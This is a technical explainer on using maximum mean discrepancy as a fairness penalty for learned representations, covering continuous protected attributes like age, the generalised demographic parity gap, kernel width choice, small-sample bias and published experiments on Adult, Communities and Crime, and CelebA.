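# Maximum mean discrepancy as a fairness penalty, and kernel smoothing over continuous protected attributes

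## Group fairness, learned representations and continuous attributes

Group fairness, in machine learning, is the study of whether a model's outputs differ systematically between people who differ in a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex, race or age on which the outputs should not depend. Leaving the attribute out of the data does not prevent such differences, because a model can pick it up through its correlations with the remaining data, as Störck, Hinder and Hammer (2026) point out in *Extending Fair Null-Space Projections for Continuous Attributes to Kernel Methods*. For example, a lender's scoring model can give higher scores to older applicants without being given their ages, because it uses length of credit history and years in the current job, which both tend to rise with age.

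Courts have begun to hear complaints of this kind about hiring software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, more than 15,000 job applicants have joined a claim that Workday's screening tools discriminated by age. In November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up the group, arguing that for most of them there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored them. The hearing is set for 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

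A common remedy acts during training. A model ordinarily learns by minimising its prediction error. Buyl, Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *FAIRRET*, describe a large class of methods that add a second term, which grows with unfairness, so that training minimises

prediction error + λ × fairness penalty.

The penalty weight λ sets how much fairness counts relative to error. The developer needs people's ages to compute the penalty, but the finished model does not need them as an input. One popular penalty is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two probability distributions. It works well for two groups but is harder to apply to age, which takes a whole range of values.

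### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

S is the protected attribute, X the other inputs, Y the true outcome and Ŷ the model's prediction. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of S. For yes-or-no decisions, this means every group gets a "yes" at the same rate. With two groups, the usual measure of failure is the gap |E[Ŷ | S=1] − E[Ŷ | S=0]|. A lender that approves 60% of men and 45% of women has a gap of 0.15.

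Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, makes the same comparison only among people whose true outcome is positive. In lending, it requires that applicants who would repay be approved at the same rate in each group. The two requirements can conflict. Suppose 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity but have a demographic parity gap of 0.20. Closing that gap would mean refusing some older people who would have repaid, or lending to some younger people who won't. Statistics can't determine which requirement is right, and Störck and colleagues leave the choice to the system's designer.

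Most work on continuous attributes starts from demographic parity. Kong, Kim and Kim (2025) show in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* that their method extends to equal opportunity if one computes the penalty only on people with Y = 1. This leaves a smaller sample to compute it from.

### Why penalise the representation

A neural network usually transforms its input in stages, which can be grouped into an encoder and a prediction head. The encoder h turns a person's data X into a vector of numbers, the representation Z = h(X). The prediction head f turns that vector into a prediction, f(Z). In Kong and colleagues' experiments on tabular data, the representation has 50 numbers and the head is a single linear layer, so most of the computation happens in the encoder.

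Penalizing only the final predictions is simpler and targets demographic parity directly, but other people may later build new heads on the same encoder, which is a reason to penalize the representation instead. Suppose the representation has two coordinates, one unrelated to age and the other nearly a copy of it. A head that predicts default from the first coordinate alone passes any test of whether its predictions depend on age. The lender then reuses the encoder to set credit limits, and the new head uses the second coordinate, so its outputs depend on age. If instead the whole distribution of the representation Z is the same at every age, then so is the distribution of f(Z) for every f, including heads trained later by people without access to ages.

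The penalty has to compare distributions of Z, not just their averages, because a nonlinear head can exploit differences that remain when the means are equal. Suppose the representation is a single number that always equals 0 for 30-year-olds and is +1 or −1 with equal probability for 60-year-olds. Both ages have mean 0, so a linear head gives them the same average output, but a head that squares its input outputs 0 for every 30-year-old and 1 for every 60-year-old.

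Requiring a fair representation is stricter than requiring one set of fair predictions, and it can remove information that the current prediction head would have used without making its predictions unfair. For this reason, Kong and colleagues themselves expected penalties on predictions alone to give better accuracy. A fair representation also protects only demographic parity. A representation independent of age overall may still depend on age among the people who would repay, so a head trained on it later can violate equal opportunity.

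### From two groups to a continuum

When the protected attribute S has two values, the data contain a sample of representations Z from each group, and the model is trained to make the two samples similar. The samples come from the two conditional distributions of interest, meaning the distributions of Z among people with each value of S, and each sample contains many observations.

Each age has its own conditional distribution. The 43-year-olds have no natural comparison group, so they must be compared with something that does not depend on S. Buyl and colleagues reach this conclusion for predictions and compare with the overall value. Kong and colleagues do the same for representations, and ask that the distribution of Z at each age be close to its distribution in the whole population.

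The distribution at each age still has to be estimated. Kong and colleagues point out that if S is truly continuous, the training data contain at most one person at any exact value, and we can learn almost nothing about the shape of a distribution from one point. The problem is a little less severe in recorded data, because forms ask for age in whole years. But training uses small batches. A batch of 1,024 people aged 17 to 90 has about 14 people per year of age on average, and often none at the oldest ages.

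The same difficulty arises with places. The racial composition of a neighbourhood is a percentage. Störck and colleagues observe that social scientists commonly analyse it as one, for example in studies of police shootings and traffic citations, while machine-learning researchers tend to convert it into categories first. They also cite a 2023 survey of age bias in AI, in which Chu and colleagues criticise the field for wrongly treating age as a category. Dividing the range into bins does at least give researchers groups to compare. FREM, Kong and colleagues' method, instead uses data from people of nearby ages, giving less weight to those further away in age.

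### The GDP gap

Demographic parity itself needs a version for continuous attributes, if only to measure whether any of these methods succeed. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Demographic Parity for Group Fairness*, supplied the one that most later work uses. Let m(s) = E[Ŷ | S = s] be the mean prediction at attribute value s, and let m̄ = E[Ŷ] be the overall mean. The generalised demographic parity gap, or GDP, is the average distance between them:

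GDP = E_S |m(S) − m̄|.

The average is over the population, so common ages count for more than rare ones. For example, an employer might have applicants who are all 25, 45 or 65 years old and a screening model that scores each of them between 0 and 1.

| Age | Share of applicants | Mean score | Distance from overall mean | Contribution to GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
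| 45 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 65 | 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

The overall mean is 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.60, and the GDP gap is 0.10, half of which comes from the oldest fifth of applicants.

Because GDP weights each age by its share of applicants, it can be small even when the model treats a few people very badly. If 1% of applicants are a certain age and the model scores them 0.5 below the average, that age adds only 0.005 to GDP.

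GDP values are also not on the same scale as the ordinary two-group gap. If a share p of people belongs to group 1, that group's mean lies (1 − p) times the two-group gap away from the overall mean, and the other group's mean lies p times the gap away. Weighting each distance by its group's share gives the relation that Jiang and colleagues prove:

GDP = 2p(1 − p) × two-group gap.

When two groups are the same size, a gap of 0.20 between them gives a GDP of 0.10. When the groups are split 90/10, the same gap gives a GDP of only 0.036.

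Finally, GDP depends only on mean predictions, so for graded scores a gap of zero guarantees equal means but not equal distributions. Suppose every 25-year-old scores 0.5, while half of the 65-year-olds score 0.1 and the other half 0.9. The GDP gap is zero, but an employer who interviews everyone above 0.6 will see half of the older applicants and none of the younger ones. Kong and colleagues write that a zero gap implies that prediction and attribute are independent, which is true for yes-or-no predictions but not for graded scores in general.

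Computing GDP from real data requires estimating m(s), and again there are too few people at each value. GDP therefore also needs bins or smoothing. Estimating one average at each age is easier, though, than comparing whole distributions of 50-number vectors, which the penalty requires.

### Two kernels

A kernel here is a function that takes two inputs and returns a large number when they are close together. Smoothed MMD penalties use two kernels on different objects, and the kernels are easy to confuse.

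The representation kernel k compares two representations, and σ is its width. Its usual form is

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2σ²).

It belongs to the definition of MMD, and σ affects which differences between two distributions the penalty registers.

The smoothing kernel K compares two values of the protected attribute, and γ is its width. Its usual form has the same bell shape,

K(s, s′) = exp(−(s − s′)² / 2γ²),

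up to a constant that cancels once the weights are scaled to sum to one. K decides how much a person of one age counts when estimating the distribution at another. With γ at 5 years and 40 as the target age, a 45-year-old carries about 0.61 of the weight of a 40-year-old, and a 60-year-old about 0.0003.

With two groups, the penalty uses the representation kernel k but not the smoothing kernel K over the protected attribute. The parameter σ affects how the penalty compares representations, while the smoothing width γ affects whose representations it compares. Notation varies between papers. Kong and colleagues write κ for the representation kernel and h for the encoder, whereas Jiang and colleagues use h for the smoothing width.

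### Adult, Communities and Crime, and the trade-off curve

Adult, one of two public datasets that recur in this literature, is drawn from the 1994 US census. The task is to predict whether each person's income exceeds $50,000, and the protected attribute is age. Kong and colleagues list 32,561 training records. They explain that a large gap would mean the model labels older people as well off more often, which could deprive them of support meant for people on low incomes. If a lender used the same predictions, the gap would favour older people.

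In Communities and Crime, each row is a US community. The task is to predict its crime rate, and the protected attribute is the share of its residents who are Black. A large gap means that the model predicts more crime as that share rises, and Störck and colleagues mention police allocation as a use where this would matter. Deleting the attribute fails because other inputs vary with it. When Kong and colleagues sorted the communities into five groups by Black share, the distributions of inputs such as the poverty rate and the proportion of children living with two parents shifted from group to group. The dataset is small, with 1,794 communities for training and 200 for testing in their setup, so narrow differences between methods on it deserve little weight.

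Both datasets are open to criticism. Störck and colleagues say that fairness datasets are generally lacking and that it is debatable how sensible the widely used ones are. They still use Communities and Crime, but take their income task from a newer collection that Ding and colleagues built from the American Community Survey and presented in the 2021 paper *Retiring Adult*.

Researchers compare methods on such data with a trade-off curve. They train a model with λ = 0, retrain it with increasing values of λ, and plot each model's accuracy against its GDP gap (or another fairness measure). Discarding every model that another beats on both measures leaves the Pareto front. One method is better than another at a given gap if it is more accurate there, but two curves can cross, so comparing a single point from each method is weak evidence of which is better overall.

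At one end of the curve is the unpenalised model, which reaches an accuracy of about 0.847 on Adult in Kong and colleagues' experiments. At the other end is a model that gives everyone the same answer, which has a gap of exactly zero but is useless. About 76% of the people in Adult earn $50,000 or less, so always answering "no" scores 0.76, which leaves a range of about nine percentage points for comparing methods. On some data there is almost no range. When Störck and colleagues predicted commuting times in Montana, with age as the protected attribute, most methods did no better than always predicting the average, even without the fairness penalty.

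## How maximum mean discrepancy measures the gap between two groups

Suppose we have two groups, such as people under 40 and people 40 or over. Let Z be the representation of a random member of the first group, with distribution P, and let W be the representation of a random member of the second, with distribution Q. A fairness penalty needs a single number that is zero when P and Q are equal and grows as they move apart. The developer must be able to compute it from a sample of each group.

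MMD comes from statistics, where *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) used it to test whether two samples, such as gene measurements from two laboratories, come from the same distribution. The idea is to imagine a critic who scores every possible representation with a function f, chosen to make the two groups' average scores differ as much as possible. In a fairness setting, f stands for a prediction head that someone might later train, so the critic looks for the head with the largest gap in mean predictions between the groups.

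### Integral probability metrics

The largest gap the critic can reach is an integral probability metric, or IPM:

IPM(P, Q) = max |E f(Z) − E f(W)|, over all f in a set F.

If F, the set of functions the critic may use, includes every function, the distance between any two different distributions is infinite, because multiplying f by 10 also multiplies the gap by 10. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) call this version useless in practice in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification*.

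Capping the scores at −1 and 1 gives the total variation distance, which is finite but still hard to estimate from samples. When representations are continuous, no two people have the same one. The critic can therefore score everyone in the first sample +1 and everyone in the second −1, reaching the maximum gap of 2 even if the two groups have the same distribution.

The remedy is to require smooth functions, which give similar scores to similar representations. Gretton and colleagues want the function class F to be rich enough that the gap is zero only when P and Q are equal, but restrictive enough that estimates from samples converge quickly. They choose the unit ball of a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

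An RKHS is a space of functions built from a kernel. With the Gaussian representation kernel k, the function k(c, ·) is a bump of height 1 and width σ centred on the point c. The space contains every weighted sum of such bumps, f(z) = Σ aᵢ k(cᵢ, z), where the weights may be negative, together with the limits of such sums. Each function has a norm, given by

‖f‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ aⱼ k(cᵢ, cⱼ),

and the unit ball is the set of functions with a norm of at most 1. The norm is large for functions that change a lot over a short distance. For example, with σ = 1, a function that equals 1 at z = 0 and −1 at z = 2 needs a norm of at least 1.5. To make the same change between 0 and 0.1, it needs a norm of at least 20. A critic confined to the unit ball can still give different scores to two very similar people, but the difference has to be small.

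MMD is the IPM for this choice of F.

### Why the maximum has a closed form

For most choices of F, someone has to search for the critic's best function. For the unit ball of an RKHS the answer is a formula, because the space has an inner product with the reproducing property

f(z) = ⟨f, k(z, ·)⟩.

The value of f at z is its inner product with the bump centred there. Averaging both sides over the first group gives E f(Z) = ⟨f, μ_P⟩, where μ_P = E k(Z, ·) is the mean embedding of P. It is the average of the bumps centred on the group's members. The same holds for Q, so the critic's gap is

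E f(Z) − E f(W) = ⟨f, μ_P − μ_Q⟩.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the inner product of a fixed vector with a vector of length at most 1 is largest when the two point in the same direction, and it then equals the length of the fixed vector. Hence

MMD(P, Q) = ‖μ_P − μ_Q‖.

Squaring and expanding this, with Z′ and W′ as second, independent draws from each group, gives

MMD² = E k(Z, Z′) + E k(W, W′) − 2 E k(Z, W).

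MMD² is the average similarity within the first group, plus the average similarity within the second, minus twice the average similarity between them. If the groups have the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. The formula works for any data on which a kernel is defined, including pairs of variables, and Gretton and colleagues apply it to such pairs to derive a measure of dependence called HSIC.

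The critic's best function is proportional to μ_P − μ_Q. Gretton and colleagues call it the witness function, and it shows where the groups differ. They plotted it for a normal and a Laplace distribution with the same mean and variance. It was negative in the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass than the normal, and positive in between.

### A worked example with two estimates

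Suppose each representation is a single number, the first group's sample is {0, 1}, the second's is {1, 2}, and σ = 1. The similarity of two people is then 1 if their representations are equal, e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 if they are 1 apart, and e^(−2) ≈ 0.135 if they are 2 apart.

The simplest estimate replaces each expected value with an average over all pairs in the samples, including the pairs that match a person with themselves:

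MMD² ≈ (1/m²) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢⱼ k(wᵢ, wⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢⱼ k(zᵢ, wⱼ),

where m and n are the two sample sizes. Within the first group the four pairs have similarities 1, 1, 0.607 and 0.607, which average 0.803. The second group gives the same figure. Between the groups, the similarities are 0.607, 0.135, 1 and 0.607, with an average of 0.587. The estimate is therefore 0.803 + 0.803 − 2 × 0.587 ≈ 0.432.

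The witness function gives the same result. The bumps at 1 cancel, leaving a positive bump at 0 and a negative one at 2. Scaled to have norm 1, the function equals 0.658 at 0, zero at 1 and −0.658 at 2. It averages 0.329 over the first group and −0.329 over the second, so the gap is 0.658, and 0.658² ≈ 0.432.

The second estimate leaves out the self-pairs and divides by the number of pairs that remain, m(m − 1) in the first group and n(n − 1) in the second. Here the average similarity within each group falls to 0.607, while the average between groups stays at 0.587. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.587 ≈ 0.039, less than a tenth of the first estimate.

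Work on fair representations uses both estimates. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) keeps the self-pairs, while *MMD-B-Fair* (Deka and Sutherland, 2023) drops them.

### Small-sample bias

If one group contained only 0 and 1 and the other only 1 and 2, MMD² would be exactly 0.432. But the groups are usually samples from larger populations, and then self-pairs distort the estimate. A person's similarity to themselves is always 1, so self-pairs raise the average similarity within each group but not the average between groups.

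The size of the distortion is easy to derive when P and Q are equal. Let c = E k(Z, Z′) be the expected similarity of two different people. Of the m² pairs in the first sample, m are self-pairs with similarity 1, and the other m(m − 1) have an expected similarity of c. Their average is c + (1 − c)/m. In the same way, the second sample's average is c + (1 − c)/n, and the average between samples is c. The expected value of the estimate is therefore

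(1 − c)(1/m + 1/n),

although the true MMD² is zero. This is the small-sample bias. When P and Q differ, the same argument gives a bias of (1 − E k(Z, Z′))/m + (1 − E k(W, W′))/n on top of the true value.

For example, suppose the representation follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 in both groups, and σ = 1. Then c = 1/√3 ≈ 0.577. The table shows the average estimate with self-pairs when the group means are equal and when they are half a standard deviation apart. In the second case, the true MMD² is 0.047.

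| People in each group | Equal groups | Means half a standard deviation apart |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.132 |
| 100 | 0.0085 | 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 0.0008 | 0.048 |

With 10 people in each group, the bias is larger than the difference the estimate is supposed to measure. The bias hardly matters with 1,000 people per group, but splitting an attribute such as age into many bins makes the groups small again.

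Dropping the self-pairs removes the bias, so the estimate equals the true MMD² on average over repeated samples. Gretton and colleagues point out that this estimate can be negative. When the distributions are equal, it must sometimes be negative to average zero. For example, if both samples were {0, 1}, it would be −0.393. Removing the bias doesn't remove the noise, so with two people in each group, we can't infer much about the population from either 0.432 or 0.039.

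### Characteristic kernels

A kernel is characteristic if MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) gives three kernels that fail this condition. With a constant kernel, all pairs are equally similar, so MMD is always zero. With the linear kernel k(z, z′) = zᵀz′, MMD is the distance between the group means, so it misses the difference in the earlier example of 30-year-olds at 0 and 60-year-olds at ±1. The quadratic kernel (1 + zᵀz′)² also compares covariances, so it detects that difference, but it still misses differences between distributions that have the same means and covariances.

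The Gaussian kernel is characteristic. In the same example, with σ = 1, it gives MMD² = 1 + 0.568 − 2 × 0.607 ≈ 0.355.

The proof for kernels that depend only on z − z′ uses Fourier analysis. Any distribution has a Fourier transform, which splits it into coarse patterns (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). MMD² is a weighted total of the squared differences between the two distributions' transforms, and the kernel sets the weights. The kernel is characteristic exactly when every range of frequencies gets some weight. The Gaussian's weights are positive at every frequency ω, but they fall as exp(−σ²ω²/2), so differences in fine detail add very little to MMD². Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of kernels, two distributions can differ substantially and still have an MMD below any given positive threshold.

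The guarantee from a characteristic kernel applies only when MMD is exactly zero, which training rarely achieves. When MMD is small but positive, its definition gives a weaker guarantee that, for any head f in the RKHS, the two groups' mean outputs differ by at most ‖f‖ × MMD. This bound is useful for smooth heads, but much less so for a head whose output changes sharply between similar people, because such a head has a large norm.

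A finite sample can't show that MMD, or any other distance between distributions, is exactly zero. Gretton and colleagues illustrate this by drawing m² points from P and letting Q be the distribution that picks one of those points at random. Q can produce only finitely many distinct points and P need not be limited in this way, but a sample of m points from Q will usually contain no repeats, and it is then indistinguishable from a sample from P.

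### What σ controls

The width σ determines how far apart two representations must be before the kernel treats them as different. The next table gives the true MMD² between two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 whose means differ by 1.

| σ | MMD² |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.177 |
| 10 | 0.0097 |
| 100 | 0.0001 |

When the kernel width σ is very small, almost all pairs of different people have a similarity near zero, so all three averages in the formula are close to zero. If the samples have no ties, the estimate without self-pairs goes to zero as σ shrinks, while the estimate with self-pairs goes to 1/m + 1/n, however much the groups differ. When σ is very large, every pair has a similarity near 1, so the three averages all approach 1 and cancel.

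Gretton and colleagues set σ to the median distance between points in the combined sample, a compromise between the two extremes that they describe as a heuristic. It does at least adapt to the number of dimensions. If a representation has 50 independent coordinates, each with standard deviation 1, two people are typically about 10 apart. Their similarity would be about e^(−50), effectively zero, with σ = 1, but about 0.61 with σ = 10.

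A large σ also makes MMD² depend mainly on the difference in means. When σ is much larger than the distances in the data, MMD² is approximately the squared difference in means divided by σ², so the critic is nearly restricted to linear functions. For a group that is always at 0 and one that is always at 1, MMD² falls from 0.787 when σ = 1 to 0.010 when σ = 10. For the group at 0 and the group split between +1 and −1, which have equal means, it falls from 0.355 to 0.00007.

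Statisticians who use MMD for testing have less reason to worry about large widths. *Generalized Kernel Two-Sample Tests* (2020) cites a 2015 finding that the power of the Gaussian test, its chance of detecting a real difference, does not depend on σ once σ exceeds the median distance. A test compares the estimate with a threshold, and both shrink as σ grows, but a penalty has no threshold, so a wide kernel weakens it unless the developer raises λ. Raising λ does not restore the balance between differences in means and other differences.

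The Gaussian kernel depends only on the ratio of distance to width, so dividing every representation by 10 has the same effect as multiplying σ by 10. With σ fixed at 1, an encoder that moved the 60-year-olds from ±1 to ±0.1 would cut MMD² from 0.355 to 0.00007, but a head that squares its input and multiplies by 100 would still separate the two ages perfectly. To prevent this, Deka and Sutherland used a grid of Gaussian kernels with different widths and found that it gave fairer results than a single kernel. *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics* (Ni and Huo, 2024) describes a related option, taking the largest MMD over a family of kernels.

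### Wasserstein distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence

Two other distances are common in machine learning. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance the first group's representations must move to match the second group's. It is also an integral probability metric (IPM), whose critic can be any function that changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each group's probability density with the average of the two densities at every point.

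In the table, the first group stays at {0, 1} while the second moves steadily away from it. The figures are calculated by treating each group as a complete distribution, with σ = 1 for MMD.

| Second group | MMD² | Wasserstein | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} | 0.432 | 1 | 0.347 |
| {1.01, 2.01} | 0.440 | 1.01 | 0.693 |
| {11, 12} | 1.607 | 11 | 0.693 |
| {101, 102} | 1.607 | 101 | 0.693 |

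The Jensen–Shannon divergence reaches its maximum when two groups have no values in common, even if their values differ by only 0.01. Continuous samples almost never share a value, so a developer first has to estimate each group's density, which is hard in 50 dimensions, or train a classifier to tell the groups apart.

The Wasserstein distance behaves best in this table. MMD stops growing once the groups are several widths apart, and a penalty that no longer changes can't guide training. But the Wasserstein distance takes more computation. In more than one dimension, Sriperumbudur and colleagues estimate it in their paper on φ-divergences by solving a linear program with one unknown score per person and a constraint for every pair. A batch of 1,024 people has 523,776 pairs, and training would have to solve a new program for each batch. MMD uses the same pairs but only averages their similarities.

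MMD also needs less data than the Wasserstein distance in high dimensions. Sriperumbudur and colleagues report in their paper on Hilbert space embeddings that, for kernels such as the Gaussian, the error of the estimated MMD shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, while estimates of the Wasserstein distance converge slowly when there are many. But even a precise estimate of MMD may not be sensitive to differences between groups. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) argues that tests based on MMD lose power as the number of dimensions grows.

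## Training an encoder with an MMD penalty for two groups

Let Z₀ and Z₁ stand for the representations of people with S = 0 and S = 1. A developer who uses MMD as a fairness penalty trains the encoder h and the prediction head f together to minimise

prediction error + λ × MMD²(Z₀, Z₁).

Most methods square the MMD, because the square is a simple combination of kernel averages.

### One training step

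Neural networks usually learn from mini-batches, which are small random samples of the training data. With an MMD penalty, each step goes as follows:

1. Draw a mini-batch of, say, 256 people and run the encoder on each of them.
2. Run the prediction head on the representations and average the prediction errors.
3. Split the representations by group and average the kernel k over three sets of pairs: within the first group, within the second, and between the two.
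4. Combine the three averages into MMD², multiply by λ and add the result to the prediction error.
5. Compute the gradient of this total with respect to every weight in the network, and move each weight a little in the direction that lowers the total.

Only step 3 uses the protected attribute. The head's weights affect only the prediction error, so the penalty directly affects only the encoder.

The gradient first says how the penalty would change if each representation moved, and the chain rule then converts this into changes to the encoder's weights. Take person i in the first group, with m people in that group, n in the other, and a Gaussian kernel. The direction that lowers the penalty fastest is

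(2/mσ²) × [ (1/m) Σⱼ (zᵢ − zⱼ) k(zᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/n) Σⱼ (wⱼ − zᵢ) k(zᵢ, wⱼ) ].

The first sum pushes the person away from their own group, and the second pulls them towards the other group. Together, they move each person from regions where their own group is over-represented to regions where the other group is.

In the earlier example, with samples {0, 1} and {1, 2} and σ = 1, the first group's members at 0 and 1 move right at speeds of 0.135 and 0.607. The second group's members at 2 and 1 move left at the same speeds. A step of 0.1 moves the samples to about {0.01, 1.06} and {0.94, 1.99}, and the estimated MMD² falls from 0.432 to 0.359. The two people who started at 1 move in opposite directions because the other members of their groups are on opposite sides of them.

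The force between two people's encodings is proportional to d × exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between the encodings and σ is the kernel width. It peaks at d = σ, drops to about 5% of the peak at 3σ, and is practically zero at 5σ. The penalty therefore can't guide training when the groups start many kernel widths apart.

The encoder can't move each person's representation independently, because it applies the same weights to everyone. People with similar inputs tend to move together. Training also follows the gradient of the prediction error, which often points in the opposite direction from the gradient of the MMD penalty.

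### The Variational Fair Autoencoder

In 2015, Louizos and colleagues used this penalty in the Variational Fair Autoencoder. An autoencoder learns by compressing each input into a representation and reconstructing the input from it. Theirs gives the protected attribute S to the decoder, which does the reconstruction, so the representation doesn't need to carry S. The model also assumes in advance that the representation and S are independent.

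These measures don't guarantee independence, because the representation also has to predict the label Y. If older people are more likely to earn over $50,000, a representation that predicts income well will tend to differ by age. Louizos and colleagues added the MMD penalty to remove the information about the protected attribute that enters through the label.

They tested the model on Adult, on 147,473 patient records from the Heritage Health Prize, and on 1,000 German credit records. The protected attribute S was age in the first two, treated as having only two values, and gender in the third. They then trained new classifiers to predict S from the representations, to check whether information about S remained.

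On Adult, an older method by Zemel and colleagues had the best accuracy and the smallest gap in predictions, but a random forest could still recover S from its representation. The Variational Fair Autoencoder removed S most effectively, and its gap in predictions was considerably smaller with the MMD penalty than without it. The health data are of little use for judging how much accuracy is lost, because only 15% of patients went into hospital and every classifier seemed to predict that nobody would.

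The same penalty can improve accuracy when the attribute is irrelevant to the task. In a test on photographs of 38 people, the task was to identify the person, and the attribute was the direction of the light, which had five possible values. Accuracy at identifying people rose from 78% to 85%. A linear classifier predicted the lighting direction correctly 96% of the time from the original images, but only 57% of the time from the learned representation. The representation still held much of the lighting information, since guessing among five equally common directions would be right 20% of the time.

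With more than two groups, Louizos and colleagues compare each group's representations with those of all groups combined. A continuous attribute requires the same comparison.

Louizos and colleagues also replaced the kernel averages with an approximation called random Fourier features, which turns each representation into D random cosines, averages these within each group, and takes the squared distance between the two averages. The number of operations grows in proportion to the batch size instead of its square. They describe this as typically much faster, but by a rough count it needs fewer operations only when the batch is larger than D, and they used a D of 500 with batches of 100. A finite set of features also lacks the guarantee that a characteristic kernel gives, because two different distributions can have the same 500 averages.

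### Penalising scores or logits instead

In 2019, Prost and colleagues at Google applied MMD to a model's final scores in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*. They considered systems that flag abusive comments or reject loan applications, where a positive prediction is bad for the person. They wanted equal false positive rates, so they compared the groups' scores only among people whose true label was negative. Their framework, MinDiff, requires the protected attribute for only a fraction of the training data.

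An earlier version of the method penalised the correlation between score and group. On the Adult dataset, with sex as the protected attribute, the unpenalised model was 84.5% accurate and had a false positive rate gap of 0.12. The correlation penalty could not bring the gap below 0.02, while the MMD penalty brought it below 0.01 with accuracy above 83%. At small penalty weights, the two penalties did equally well. Prost and colleagues suspect that the correlation penalty left a larger gap because it doesn't match the full distributions of scores.

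They also tried both penalties on two large production systems. In a classifier, the protected group's false positive rate was 5.22 times the majority's with the correlation penalty and 2.82 times with MMD. In a recommender system, MMD's advantage was smaller, cutting the gap in ranking accuracy by 65% compared with 60% for the correlation penalty. Neither system lost performance on its main task.

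A third option is to apply the penalty to the logit, the number a classifier computes just before converting it into a probability. *Toward Fairness via Maximum Mean Discrepancy Regularization on Logits Space* (Chung, Chiu and colleagues, 2024) splits each mini-batch by group and true label, and adds up the MMD² between groups within each label. The target is equalised odds, which requires the groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates.

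They tested the method on CelebA, a dataset of over 200,000 face photographs. For predicting whether a face had a "big nose", with sex as the protected attribute, the penalty reduced the equalised-odds gap from 21.4 to 0.5, while accuracy fell from 84.7% to 82.4%. It did less well for predicting "attractive", with being young as the protected attribute, where the gap only fell from 20.7 to 11.2. A rival penalty that fits a normal distribution to each group's logits reduced the gap to 11.0 there, but with lower accuracy.

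The choice among these three places depends partly on who will use the model. A penalty on scores or logits covers only the current head, while a penalty on the representation is meant to cover later heads too. But with a batch of a few hundred people, comparing two distributions of scores, which are single numbers, is much easier than comparing two distributions of 50-number vectors.

The choice between scores and logits also affects which gaps are large. Logits of 5 and 8 correspond to probabilities of 0.993 and 0.9997. A penalty on logits with σ = 1 treats these as far apart, although they would rarely lead to different decisions.

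### Representations that change scale

A fixed σ is more of a problem for representations than for scores. An encoder can lower the penalty by shrinking its representations, and a linear head can compensate with larger weights. Even without this shortcut, the scale of the representations may change during training, so a σ that works at the start may not work later.

Logits can't be rescaled as freely, because dividing them by 10 makes every prediction less confident, which raises the prediction error of an accurate model. Probabilities always lie between 0 and 1. These limits on scale may be why Prost and colleagues could find a simple rule for setting σ. Values between about 0.1 and 0.5 worked best, close to the standard deviation of the scores.

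For representations, developers can use several widths at once, as Deka and Sutherland do, but an encoder can still shrink differences until they are small compared with every width. Developers can also rescale the representations to a standard size before computing the penalty, or reset σ to the median distance in each batch. Using the median makes the penalty's value independent of scale, but its gradient is independent of scale only if the software differentiates through the median instead of treating σ as a constant.

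### Small batches and biased gradients

Mini-batch training depends on gradients that are right on average, because the noise in each batch's gradient then largely cancels over many steps. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) points out that the small-sample bias of the MMD estimate with self-pairs can also bias the gradient.

The bias shrinks as the encodings within each group move closer together, so minimizing the biased penalty pulls them together even when this doesn't make the groups more alike. A constant bias would do no harm, because it would have no gradient.

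Including self-pairs also weakens the gradient's push between members of the same group, to (m − 1)/m of its proper strength. With two people per group, as in the example of {0, 1} and {1, 2}, the push is half as strong as it should be. Without self-pairs, the person at 0 in that example moves left at a speed of 0.168 instead of right at 0.135.

Rychener and colleagues show that dropping the self-pairs makes the gradient of squared MMD correct on average. This doesn't hold for MMD itself, because the square root of an unbiased estimate is generally biased.

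The unbiased formula needs at least two people from each group. If a group makes up 5% of the population, about 16% of random batches of 64 contain fewer than two of its members. At 2%, about 63% do. Rychener and colleagues therefore keep adding people to a batch until both groups have two. Stopping at that point distorts the mix of people in the batch, so they reweight the prediction errors to compensate. With a fixed dataset, it is easier to draw from each group separately in proportion to its size.

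The experiments apply the penalty to predictions and use the energy distance, a form of squared MMD whose kernel has no width to set. In a simulated regression task with batches of about four people, training with biased gradients stalled at a high loss after roughly 500 examples, while training with unbiased gradients quickly reached a lower loss. With batches of 50, training with biased gradients also reached a good solution, but slowly.

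The pattern was similar on a real dataset about drug use, with 1,413 people for training. The accuracy and fairness of the biased version depended heavily on batch size, while the unbiased version gave similar results at every size. The test set had only 472 people, but the averages come from ten repetitions.

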